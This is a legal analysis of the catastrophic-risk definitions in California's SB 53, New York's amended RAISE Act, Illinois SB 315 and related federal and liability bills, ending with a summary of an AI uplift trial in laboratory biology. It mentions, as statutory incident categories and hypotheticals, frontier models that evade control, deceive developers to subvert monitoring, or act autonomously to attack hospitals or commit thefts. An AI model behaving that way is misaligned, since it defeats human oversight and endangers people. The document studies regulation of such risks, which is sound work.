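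The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argued that the words "assist in a cyberattack" in the July definition covered what criminals could already do with ordinary software. They also complained that "single incident" and "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted each other. The final act dropped "assist in a cyberattack" and "scheme, or course of conduct". The groups also asked legislators to exclude "publicly available data" and "nonmaterial contribution", and two of the final act's three exclusions roughly match those requests.

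The bill kept the verb "materially contribute" through every round of changes, and neither committee analysis gives a reason for it. The committee came closest in July, when it quoted the working group's advice that policymakers should consider a model's *marginal* risk, meaning the risk it adds to what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee presented the definition as a way of following that advice. It then explained the list of dangerous capabilities and the size of the harm, but not why the bill says "materially contribute" instead of SB 1047's "materially enabled".

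Other descriptions of the definition left out "materially contribute". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which senators had before their final vote, describes catastrophic risks as "events causing" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The trade group Chamber of Progress attacked the words "materially likely", which do not appear in the July 8 definition. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill was closer to the text, referring to risks that could "foreseeably and materially contribute to a mass casualty incident". A developer could cite the Senate analysis as evidence that legislators meant "cause", but a one-line paraphrase is weak evidence against the words they enacted.

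Legislators had little time to discuss any of this. At the September 11 hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, transcript, 2025). The Senate gave the bill final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8 (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025).

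### What counts as a material contribution

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". In ordinary English, someone can contribute to a result that would have happened anyway, as a donor does to a campaign that would have met its target without the donation. California's jury instruction on substantial factors also refers to contribution, and requires it to be more than remote or trivial. A court would therefore have good reason to read SB 53 as requiring more than trivial help, but not proof that the harm would not have occurred without it.

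Two other parts of the act support that reading. One is in the chapter protecting employees who report dangers, where an employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her. The company can then win only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Because the but-for question comes up only after the employee has proved contribution, a contributing factor in that chapter can't mean a but-for cause. This support is limited, because the whistleblower clause concerns a different subject and lacks the word "materially".

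The other part, the combination exclusion, removes harm "caused by" a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Read literally, the clause assumes that a model can cause a harm without materially contributing to it. This makes sense if "materially" excludes causes that were necessary but minor. Suppose an attacker can't read a delivery notice for a stolen canister of chlorine, a model translates it, and he collects the canister an hour before the depot closes for good. The attack would not have happened without the translation, so the model is a but-for cause, but few people would call the translation a material contribution.

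The best argument for a stricter reading is the working group's emphasis on marginal risk. A developer might argue that a model contributes nothing material if attackers could do just as well without it. But the working group compared foundation models with earlier technologies, not with one another, and the act already addresses the comparison to search engines by excluding public information. Reading "contribute" as "make possible" would apply that comparison a second time, and more strictly.

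On the reading suggested here, materiality would seldom decide a weapons case by itself, because the model must already have given expert-level assistance. Materiality would matter when that assistance was unneeded. For example, a chemist who knows how to make a nerve agent might ask a model to check her method, and the model might correctly tell her that it will work. If 90 people die, the model gave expert-level help but contributed little. If it instead caught an error that would have delayed her by two months, it contributed materially, even though she would have found the error eventually.

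### When more than one model is involved

The definition uses the words "a frontier model" twice. A developer's activity with a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, and the harm must arise from an incident involving a frontier model doing one of the three things. Because the second mention is also "a frontier model" rather than "the frontier model," the model in the developer's activity and the model in the incident may be different models from different companies.

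Suppose one company's model finds an unknown flaw in the software that runs a region's hospitals, and another company's agent, running unsupervised, uses the flaw to shut the hospitals down, killing sixty patients. Only the second company's model carried out the cyberattack, but the release of the first company's model materially contributed to deaths arising from an incident in which a frontier model carried out a cyberattack. On a literal reading, both companies must consider such an event when they assess their models. The first company could reply that "a frontier model" refers back to the model just mentioned, as it often would in loose drafting. That reading is plausible, but it would let a developer ignore its model's contribution to the most foreseeable kind of multi-model attack, and the act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

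Even on the literal reading, the model that acts must also be a *frontier* model. SB 1047 and the 2025 New York text covered autonomous crimes by any AI model if the regulated model had contributed to them. Under SB 53, if the agent that shut down the hospitals ran on a small model, its attack would not count. The developer of the frontier model that found the flaw could leave the scenario out of its assessment, unless its own model had also evaded control or conducted part of the attack without supervision.

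The combination exclusion adds almost nothing, because a developer's activities can hardly contribute materially to a harm if its model did not. The clause most likely comes from a longer one in SB 1047, which tested whether the model contributed to the other software's ability to cause harm, rather than to the harm itself. Legislators also dropped the words "including other models" after "other software". An AI model is software in the ordinary sense, so the clause probably still covers a combination of two models. If it doesn't, little changes, because the main definition already excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

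Under the public-information exclusion, a developer can disregard the risk from information its model outputs if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The act defines a foundation model as any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Because the definition has no minimum size, a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's model, or even a much smaller one, gives the same answer.

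SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as alternative sources. If a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 operations had given the same toxin recipe to anybody who asked, a developer could have cited that model under SB 1047 but can't under SB 53. This is the clearest sign in SB 53 that legislators did not want the existence of equally capable models to excuse a developer, but the restriction applies only to information. If "materially contribute" required but-for causation, a developer could still point to rival models under the main definition, and the restriction would have very little effect.

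In another respect SB 53 excuses more than SB 1047 did, because its exclusion does not depend on whether an "ordinary person" could get the information. It would cover a complete recipe in a specialist archive that is open to the public but known only to chemists, but not a recipe scattered across forty papers, since a model that assembles it produces something in a different form. The committee had made the same distinction in July, when it contrasted a search engine that finds material on deadly pathogens with a model that combines it into instructions. As under SB 1047, a developer could try to cite a website where someone had posted a model's answer, and such sources will multiply as more AI-written text appears online.

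### The verbs that trigger an incident report

A critical safety incident is any of four events, and the act links each to harm in different words:

| Event | Link | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them | "results in" | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | "resulting from the materialization" | Harm on a catastrophic scale, on a strict reading |
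| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | "causing" | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | None |

The theft and loss-of-control events require only one injured person, far less harm than a catastrophic risk requires, but they seem to require a tighter causal link. "Results in" and "causing" are easier to read as requiring but-for causation than "contribute" is. If a gang buys stolen weights and uses the model to plan a shooting that it would have carried out anyway, the theft did not clearly result in the victim's injury. The act does not address whether the gang's own decision breaks the causal link.

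The reportable event that depends on a catastrophic risk leaves a gap. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent, killing 20 people and seriously injuring no one else. Nobody stole the weights, lost control of the model or was deceived by it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of harm to *more than 50* people, so on a strict reading that risk has not materialized, and the developer need not report an attack of the kind the act is about. The state could answer that the risk did materialize, on a smaller scale than it might have, and the words "harm resulting from" give that answer some support. A developer deciding within 15 days would be wise to report, but the wording does not clearly require it.

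A developer could also claim that a disaster nobody foresaw was not the materialization of a catastrophic risk, because such a risk has to be foreseeable. The claim should usually fail, since the act lists the dangerous kinds of conduct. But it would be strongest after the most novel accidents, which are the ones the state would most want to know about.

The July version of the bill required a report whenever someone obtained a model's weights without permission, and the committee's amendments would have also required one when a model first crossed a dangerous threshold set by its developer. The final act requires neither report. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights, the developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until somebody is hurt.

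The chapter on whistleblowers has its own definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, which repeat the main ones but refer to *foundation* models instead of frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be protected when disclosing a danger from one of the company's smaller models, which the company has no duty to assess. The chapter also treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if the only result is property loss. Legislators probably chose to refer to foundation models deliberately, because the July whistleblower chapter borrowed the main definition of catastrophic risk and someone later wrote a separate one. But the term could also be left over from the July text, which regulated foundation models throughout. The employee is protected only if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial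 danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the act's other rules.

### Models that someone else changes

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "derivative". It covers modified copies through its definition of deployment, which includes making a model available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software. If a company publishes a frontier model's weights and a customer trains away its refusals, the company's deployment contributed to any harm the modified copy causes. The company could easily foresee that someone would modify the model this way.

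The computing threshold, by contrast, counts only the original training and the later modifications that "the developer applies". If a company trains a foundation model with 8×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 3×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the company has made a frontier model. If a customer does the same fine-tuning instead, the company's total stays at 8×10^25 and it has no duties. It is arguable whether the customer's result is a frontier model, but the customer is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Both models received the same amount of training, but nobody has to assess the second one or report what it does.

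Under SB 1047, a fine-tuner who used 3×10^25 operations and spent over $10 million became the developer of a new model. Under SB 53, a customer could fine-tune a model with three times as many operations, at any cost, and have no duties. A customer who used more than 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, but nothing in the act would relieve the original developer, whose release might still have materially contributed to the harm.

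In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked legislators to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. Without such a rule, they argued, accountability would be "muddled" and innovation would suffer. The final act has no such rule, but in practice its duties reach less far than the groups feared. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version itself, not when an outsider modifies one. It must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models only after discovering them, and a developer that can't see what people do with downloaded copies will discover few. The groups' wording would also have let a developer that published its weights disregard the most obvious way to misuse them, which is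 to modify them.

### What follows from the definition, and what does not

A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

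The act does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A framework could provide for deploying a model despite a serious catastrophic risk, and the company would comply with the act by following it. The developer therefore largely decides, initially, what "materially contribute" means, because it chooses which scenarios to assess and the state sees the resulting documents.

The act's ban on misleading statements is a weak check on that decision. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk because terrorists could do equally well with a rival's model. If the arguments above are right, the company has misread the act, but until a court settles the meaning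 of "materially contribute", it could argue that its reading was reasonable.

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large frontier developers are liable. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident but owes no civil penalty under the act for failing to. The committee's July amendments would have tied the amount to the danger a violation created, with up to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. Under the final act, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that a violation caused or risked any harm. A large developer that fails to report a disaster therefore owes a penalty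 even if a report would not have saved anyone.

The act does not make a developer pay for the disaster itself. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener ended a social media message about the July amendments with "No liability". The act does not limit rights under other law, so victims can still sue for negligence. They might quote the legislature's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, though such a finding creates no duty. They could not get the developer's incident report through a public-records request, because the act exempts it from disclosure.

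### Too broad and too narrow

Chamber of Progress called the definition "vague and overreaching" in July. It objected especially to including models that evade human control, because companies might face liability or investigation for what a model might enable rather than what it had done. This objection is weak as a criticism of risk assessment, since assessing a risk in advance means asking what might happen. It was stronger against the July reporting rules, under which a company could have had to report a theft that harmed nobody. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued more specifically that the definition covered risks that computers and the internet already created, and they wanted theft by deception, blackmail and cyber threats removed. Legislators kept those subjects but required the model to act without meaningful human supervision, which excludes most ordinary online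 crime in which a person uses a chatbot as a tool.

The same trade groups complained that the bill was too narrow. In September they argued that it should regulate models by risk, not developers by size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. They overstated the problem when they wrote that the bill covered frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties. But their main point holds, because a specialized toxin-design model is not a foundation model and a general model just under the computing threshold is outside the main chapter, however much either contributes to a catastrophe.

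The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its mandate does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the words "materially contribute", so the annual review may change which developers must apply those words without anyone reconsidering what they mean.

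## 2026: New York and Illinois adopt California's definition, and rival proposals appear

On March 27, 2026, within six months of Newsom signing SB 53, New York Governor Hochul signed S8828, which amended the RAISE Act she had signed in December. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it with one that copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The new article drops the term "critical harm" and the intervening human actor clause, under which harm by another person counted only if it met three conditions.

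Some of the earlier examples now have different results. In one, a chatbot helped a terrorist kill 150 people with a nerve agent. Because the developer had every reasonable filter, the deaths were not a critical harm under the 2025 text. The 2026 definition doesn't depend on the quality of the filters. The model gave expert-level assistance with a weapon, so the developer must report the attack if that help was material. An attack that kills 70 people can now count too, whereas the 2025 threshold was 100.

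New York's law also stopped covering some other events when it took on SB 53's limits. If an unsupervised agent kills people by opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant, the deaths no longer count unless the agent had evaded someone's control. Losses from a thousand separate thefts by copies of one agent are no longer added together.

Legislators also removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York's definition now covers more of the harm that people do with a model, but a developer faces a smaller maximum penalty for misreading it.

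### Eight days in March

The 2025 text was probably in force for eight days. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and it was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, 2026. She signed the amendment on March 27.

Section 3 of S8828 changed the effective date of the 2025 act to January 1, 2027, effective immediately. Under Section 5, the repeal and the new article take effect on the same date as the 2025 act. On the natural reading, the old text stopped applying on March 27 and will take effect again and be repealed on the same day in January. A lawyer could argue instead that the 2025 act had already taken effect on March 19, so the new article took effect as soon as Hochul signed it, but then the January date in Section 3 would have no effect.

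In theory, a large developer that deployed a dangerous model during that week in March would have broken the ban. To enforce it, the Attorney General would have to argue that lawmakers who were about to postpone and repeal the act still wanted it to apply for a week. A court will probably never decide what "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" meant.

### The right to blame someone else

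The new article keeps a clause from the 2025 text providing that nothing in the article prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The drafters corrected the earlier version's mistaken reference to "this subdivision".

The clause preserves an argument but gives it no particular effect. Because it is not part of the definition, a developer can't rely on it to leave terrorists out of a risk assessment. It is also of little use in a penalty case, because the Attorney General has to show only a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework. A company that reported an attack five weeks late could not excuse the delay by blaming the terrorist. It could argue that it had nothing to report because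 another company's model caused all the damage, but it wouldn't need the clause to do so.

In a negligence suit, the developer could already argue that a third party's act was a superseding cause, and the article does not change rights and remedies under other law. The clause is probably there to reassure developers, but it is broad enough to include another company's AI agent, unlike the repealed clause on human actors.

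### Illinois copies the definition

Illinois enacted the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026.

The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as consistent with California's and New York's, and the enrolled text supports this. The phrase "materially contribute", the three kinds of conduct and the three exclusions match New York's, so the combination exclusion and the public-information exclusion work the same way.

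| | New York, 2025 text | New York, 2026 text | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Causal words | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" |
| Single incident needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm another person inflicts | Counts on three conditions | No special rule | No special rule |
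| Public-information and combination exclusions | Neither | Both | Both |
| Clause on blaming "another person, entity, or factor" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The statutes differ in the provisions around the definition. In New York, giving someone a model is not deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and Illinois adds "researching" it to those purposes. Suppose a developer gives a university laboratory a copy of a model to study how it works internally, and a student uses the copy to make a toxin that kills 60 people. The developer may well have deployed the model under New York's law but has not deployed it under Illinois's, so Illinois would have to argue that handing over the copy was part of the developer's "development, storage, [or] use" of the model.

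Illinois also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents that involve foundation models below the computing threshold. This makes little sense if read literally, because the act defines every kind of critical safety incident in terms of a frontier model. Legislators presumably meant incidents that would qualify if the model met the threshold. The act's protection for employees who report a catastrophic risk is narrower than California's, because it uses the main definition, which covers only risks from frontier models.

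Illinois courts may interpret the shared definition differently from courts in the other two states. A developer could cite the Illinois Supreme Court's but-for definition of a substantial factor to argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to an attack if a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. The ordinary meaning of "contribute" weighs against this argument, as does the rule that another company's model does not count as a public source of information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard. If so, a company that writes a single framework would be wise to use the broadest plausible reading of the definition, because the framework has to satisfy courts in all three states.

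### What an auditor would have to check

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois act requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, and misleading statements. The audit covers the company rather than its models, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

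The act does not require the auditor to decide what "materially contribute" means, but the audit will be hard to do without deciding. The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose a company has no threshold for help with nerve agents because three rivals' models already answer the same questions. The omission is defensible under a but-for test, but if a contribution is enough, the framework leaves out one of the main risks the act covers. No court has ruled on this, so the auditor would have to choose a reading or, as the act allows, list the omission as a deviation and record the company's explanation.

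The exclusions raise more factual questions. If a company disregards a recipe because it is already public, the auditor should ask for the source, compare it with the recipe, and check that a foundation model did not write the source. If the company disregards harm from its model in combination with other software, the auditor should ask whether anyone tested the model with the tools that customers connect to it. The act leaves such steps to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditors have few established standards for judging claims about what an AI model contributes to a disaster.

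The audit does not cover incident reports, because the duty to report is in Section 15. An auditor could still check whether staff followed the company's own procedure for identifying incidents, which is part of the framework, but would not have to decide whether they identified incidents correctly. Some legislators may have expected the audit to cover more, because Section 17 of the act lets a developer follow federal rules in place of the Illinois ones only if the federal rules require audits of incident reporting as well as of risk assessment.

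The auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, therefore checks before any disaster how the company thinks about causation. This is a weaker check than a court's, but California and New York do not require an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* in the House on July 23, 2026. The bill uses the phrase "materially contribute" and the same combination exclusion as the three states, but changes the definition in other ways.

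The federal bill's weapons category covers help with a "cyber weapon", which the bill does not define, and requires "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of expert-level assistance. If criminals used a model's attack plan to black out a city themselves, none of the state definitions would cover the blackout. The federal definition might, if a plan or the code that carries it out counts as a cyber weapon.

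The new wording also helps developers. The bill keeps the public-information exclusion, under which another foundation model doesn't count as a public source. The weapons category has no such limit, so a developer could argue that help is "publicly available" whenever a rival's free chatbot provides it. A court could read the same limit into the weapons category, but the text does not require it.

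The reporting duty would be wider than under the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

The most important addition is a power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a provisional order for 45 days could owe $450 million for a single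 continuing violation. The maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million.

Today a company that reads "materially contribute" too narrowly risks a modest penalty, and the state may never find out. Under the federal bill, the same words would help determine whether the government could suspend the company's main product, and both sides would have to argue about them within weeks. Because the disaster would not have happened, no one could investigate how an attacker had used the model. A company would claim that its model adds nothing because several rivals' models are equally capable. If the Secretary had to show that suspending this one model would prevent the harm, that defense would often succeed, both for the company and for each rival in turn. If a material contribution were enough, the Secretary could suspend all of them.

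The word "imminent" may limit the power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a risk of harm. Read literally, any model that poses such a risk today meets this definition, even if the harm is years away. A judge would probably require the harm itself to be near, since otherwise "imminent" would add nothing. The definition would also limit the government, because the summary describes these orders as the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

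### Strict liability for the harm itself

Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act's definition determines who compensates victims. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, however careful the developer had been. Victims could sue, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

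The harms include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, $1 billion of property damage and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill adds up each harm except infrastructure disruption over twelve months, so a thousand thefts of $1.1 million each by copies of one company's agent would qualify. Those thefts would not be a single incident under the enacted laws. For deaths and injuries, the total can include harm by several models from the same developer. Families of those killed would have no claim under the bill until the hundredth death, though they could still sue for negligence.

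The bill assigns responsibility for a modified model more broadly than SB 1047 did. It places liability on every frontier developer in the "chain of development", including those that trained the base model, materially fine-tuned it, or released the weights. A developer avoids liability only if its part was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause. These developers are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect everything from any one of them, and the one that pays can recover from the others in proportion to their causal contribution. Suppose an attack does $2 billion of damage, and a court attributes 70 percent to the base model's developer and 30 percent to a second frontier company that fine-tuned it. The victims could collect the whole $2 billion from the first company, which could then claim $600 million from the second. If the second company were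 bankrupt, the first would bear that $600 million loss.

A company that publishes a model's weights would be liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derived model for five years after release. It could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, which SB 1047 would have allowed, or by arguing that nobody could have prevented the misuse, which New York's 2025 text would have allowed.

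Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims must still prove causation. The bill does not define "caused", so courts would presumably apply existing tests. If a terrorist would have succeeded without the model, the developer could deny causing the deaths. The bill also does not directly address a human criminal's intervention. Its stated purpose includes giving victims a remedy without proof of "absence of human control", but the bill uses the term "proximate cause", so a developer could still argue that the terrorist's act was a superseding cause.

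The institute's reasons, given in its findings, are that the harms could be too large for victims or downstream companies to bear or insure against, that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk, and that a few companies profit from creating it. The institute also accuses developers of using contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models. The bill would void any contract term that required a customer to cover a developer's liability under the bill.

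The weakness in this reasoning is that the bill does not make deployers, integrators, users or tool suppliers liable unless they are frontier developers of the model or affiliates of one. If a chemical company carelessly connects a model to its valves and a toxic cloud kills 200 people, the model's developer is liable without fault, while the families would have to prove a claim against the chemical company under other law. The bill lets the developer seek contribution only from other developers. Supporters could answer that developers would charge more for dangerous uses or refuse them, but a developer can do neither once it has published the weights. The bill's clauses on open weights and exemptions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term it never defines.

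### A shield that uses New York's old definition

An Illinois bill would instead limit developers' liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on February 4. Under the bill, a developer is not liable for a critical harm it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before releasing the model. The bill's definition of critical harm comes from New York's 2025 text, including "caused or materially enabled" and the two routes to harm, weapons and autonomous conduct, but omits the intervening human actor clause.

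In New York, a broad reading of "materially enabled" would have given developers more duties, but under SB 3444 it would give them more protection. A developer sued over an attack would therefore have good reason to argue that its model materially enabled it. The bill also covers more autonomous conduct, because it includes crimes that require only negligence, so its shield would be more likely to protect the developer of an agent that caused harm by opening the wrong valve.

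Suppose a developer follows its own published protocol but carelessly leaves out a filter that other companies use, and its model helps a terrorist kill people. If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people, the victims can sue for negligence, but if it kills or seriously injures 100, they must prove that the developer caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. No principle of tort law explains why the larger disaster should be harder to sue over.

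Supporters of the shield can argue that a company needs to know in advance what it must do to avoid ruinous damages, and that protection would encourage it to publish its safety practices. But the protocol has to contain only a "high-level summary" of tests and precautions, written by the developer, and a developer could faithfully follow a poor protocol. The bill would accept compliance with certain European rules or a testing agreement with a federal agency instead of its own requirements, and it would end if federal rules overlapped with it.

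Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that transparency legislation should ensure accountability, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the bill had been in the Senate's AI and Social Media committee since February, with a deadline of April 24. In May the legislature passed SB 315, which does not change existing rights and remedies, and Cunningham became one of its chief co-sponsors.

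### The position in December 2026

Only California's act is now in effect. New York's new article and the Illinois act both take effect on January 1, 2027, although the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. None of the three laws lets victims sue over violations of its disclosure and reporting rules for frontier developers, so compensation still depends on ordinary tort law.

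Congress has not overridden any of them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, though a state could argue that a law it has already enacted is not "new". The bill would leave generally applicable state law in place, presumably including negligence law.

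On November 19, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would turn the clause into a floor, so that states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so she would have to reintroduce hers.

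Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which definition is more protective, and a state law could be more protective in one respect and less in another. The July text is stronger on cyber weapons and stolen weights. But its duties for large developers apply only to companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while the states apply theirs to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

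Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December 1 panel that companies need one national standard and warned that states might define AI products differently. This argument is weak on catastrophic risk, because California, New York and Illinois already share a definition. They differ on matters such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replied that states can test approaches for Congress to copy. His own frontier AI bill, HB 286, died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", and he plans to bring it back.

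The administration has also tried to displace state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law impliedly overrides some of them. Neither is a statute, and EPIC argues that the president and the commission have no power to override state law.

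Officials in the three states could still change what the definition means or whom it covers. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the article, and could use one to explain "materially contribute". The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but cover only which models and developers the act applies to. The New York office and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency may recommend changes to any part of their acts, including the causal wording. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and the Illinois report a year later.

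## Experiments that measure one model's or one agent's share in an outcome

If New York's new office writes a rule explaining "materially contribute", or a court has to apply the phrase, someone will need evidence of what a particular model added to a disaster. Two kinds of experiment bear on this. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to AI models and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the groups do. In a failure-attribution experiment, they examine the record of a task that several AI agents failed together and try to find the agent and the step that went wrong. Uplift trials suit a developer's assessment before release, while failure attribution is closer to an investigator's work after a disaster.

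### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

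The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

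The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3 percent succeeded. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect, but the analysis puts the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent.

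Whether this is a "material" contribution depends on the legal test. By the formula from the blackout example, (*q* − *p*)/*q*, a success rate 1.42 times as high gives a probability of about 30 percent that the model made the difference in any one success, which fails a but-for test. The top of the interval, 2.62 times, gives about 62 percent, which passes. The best available evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the models of mid-2025 met that test. If "contribute" means more than trivial help, the six days saved in growing cells count toward it even if the same people would have finished eventually.

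### What an average leaves open

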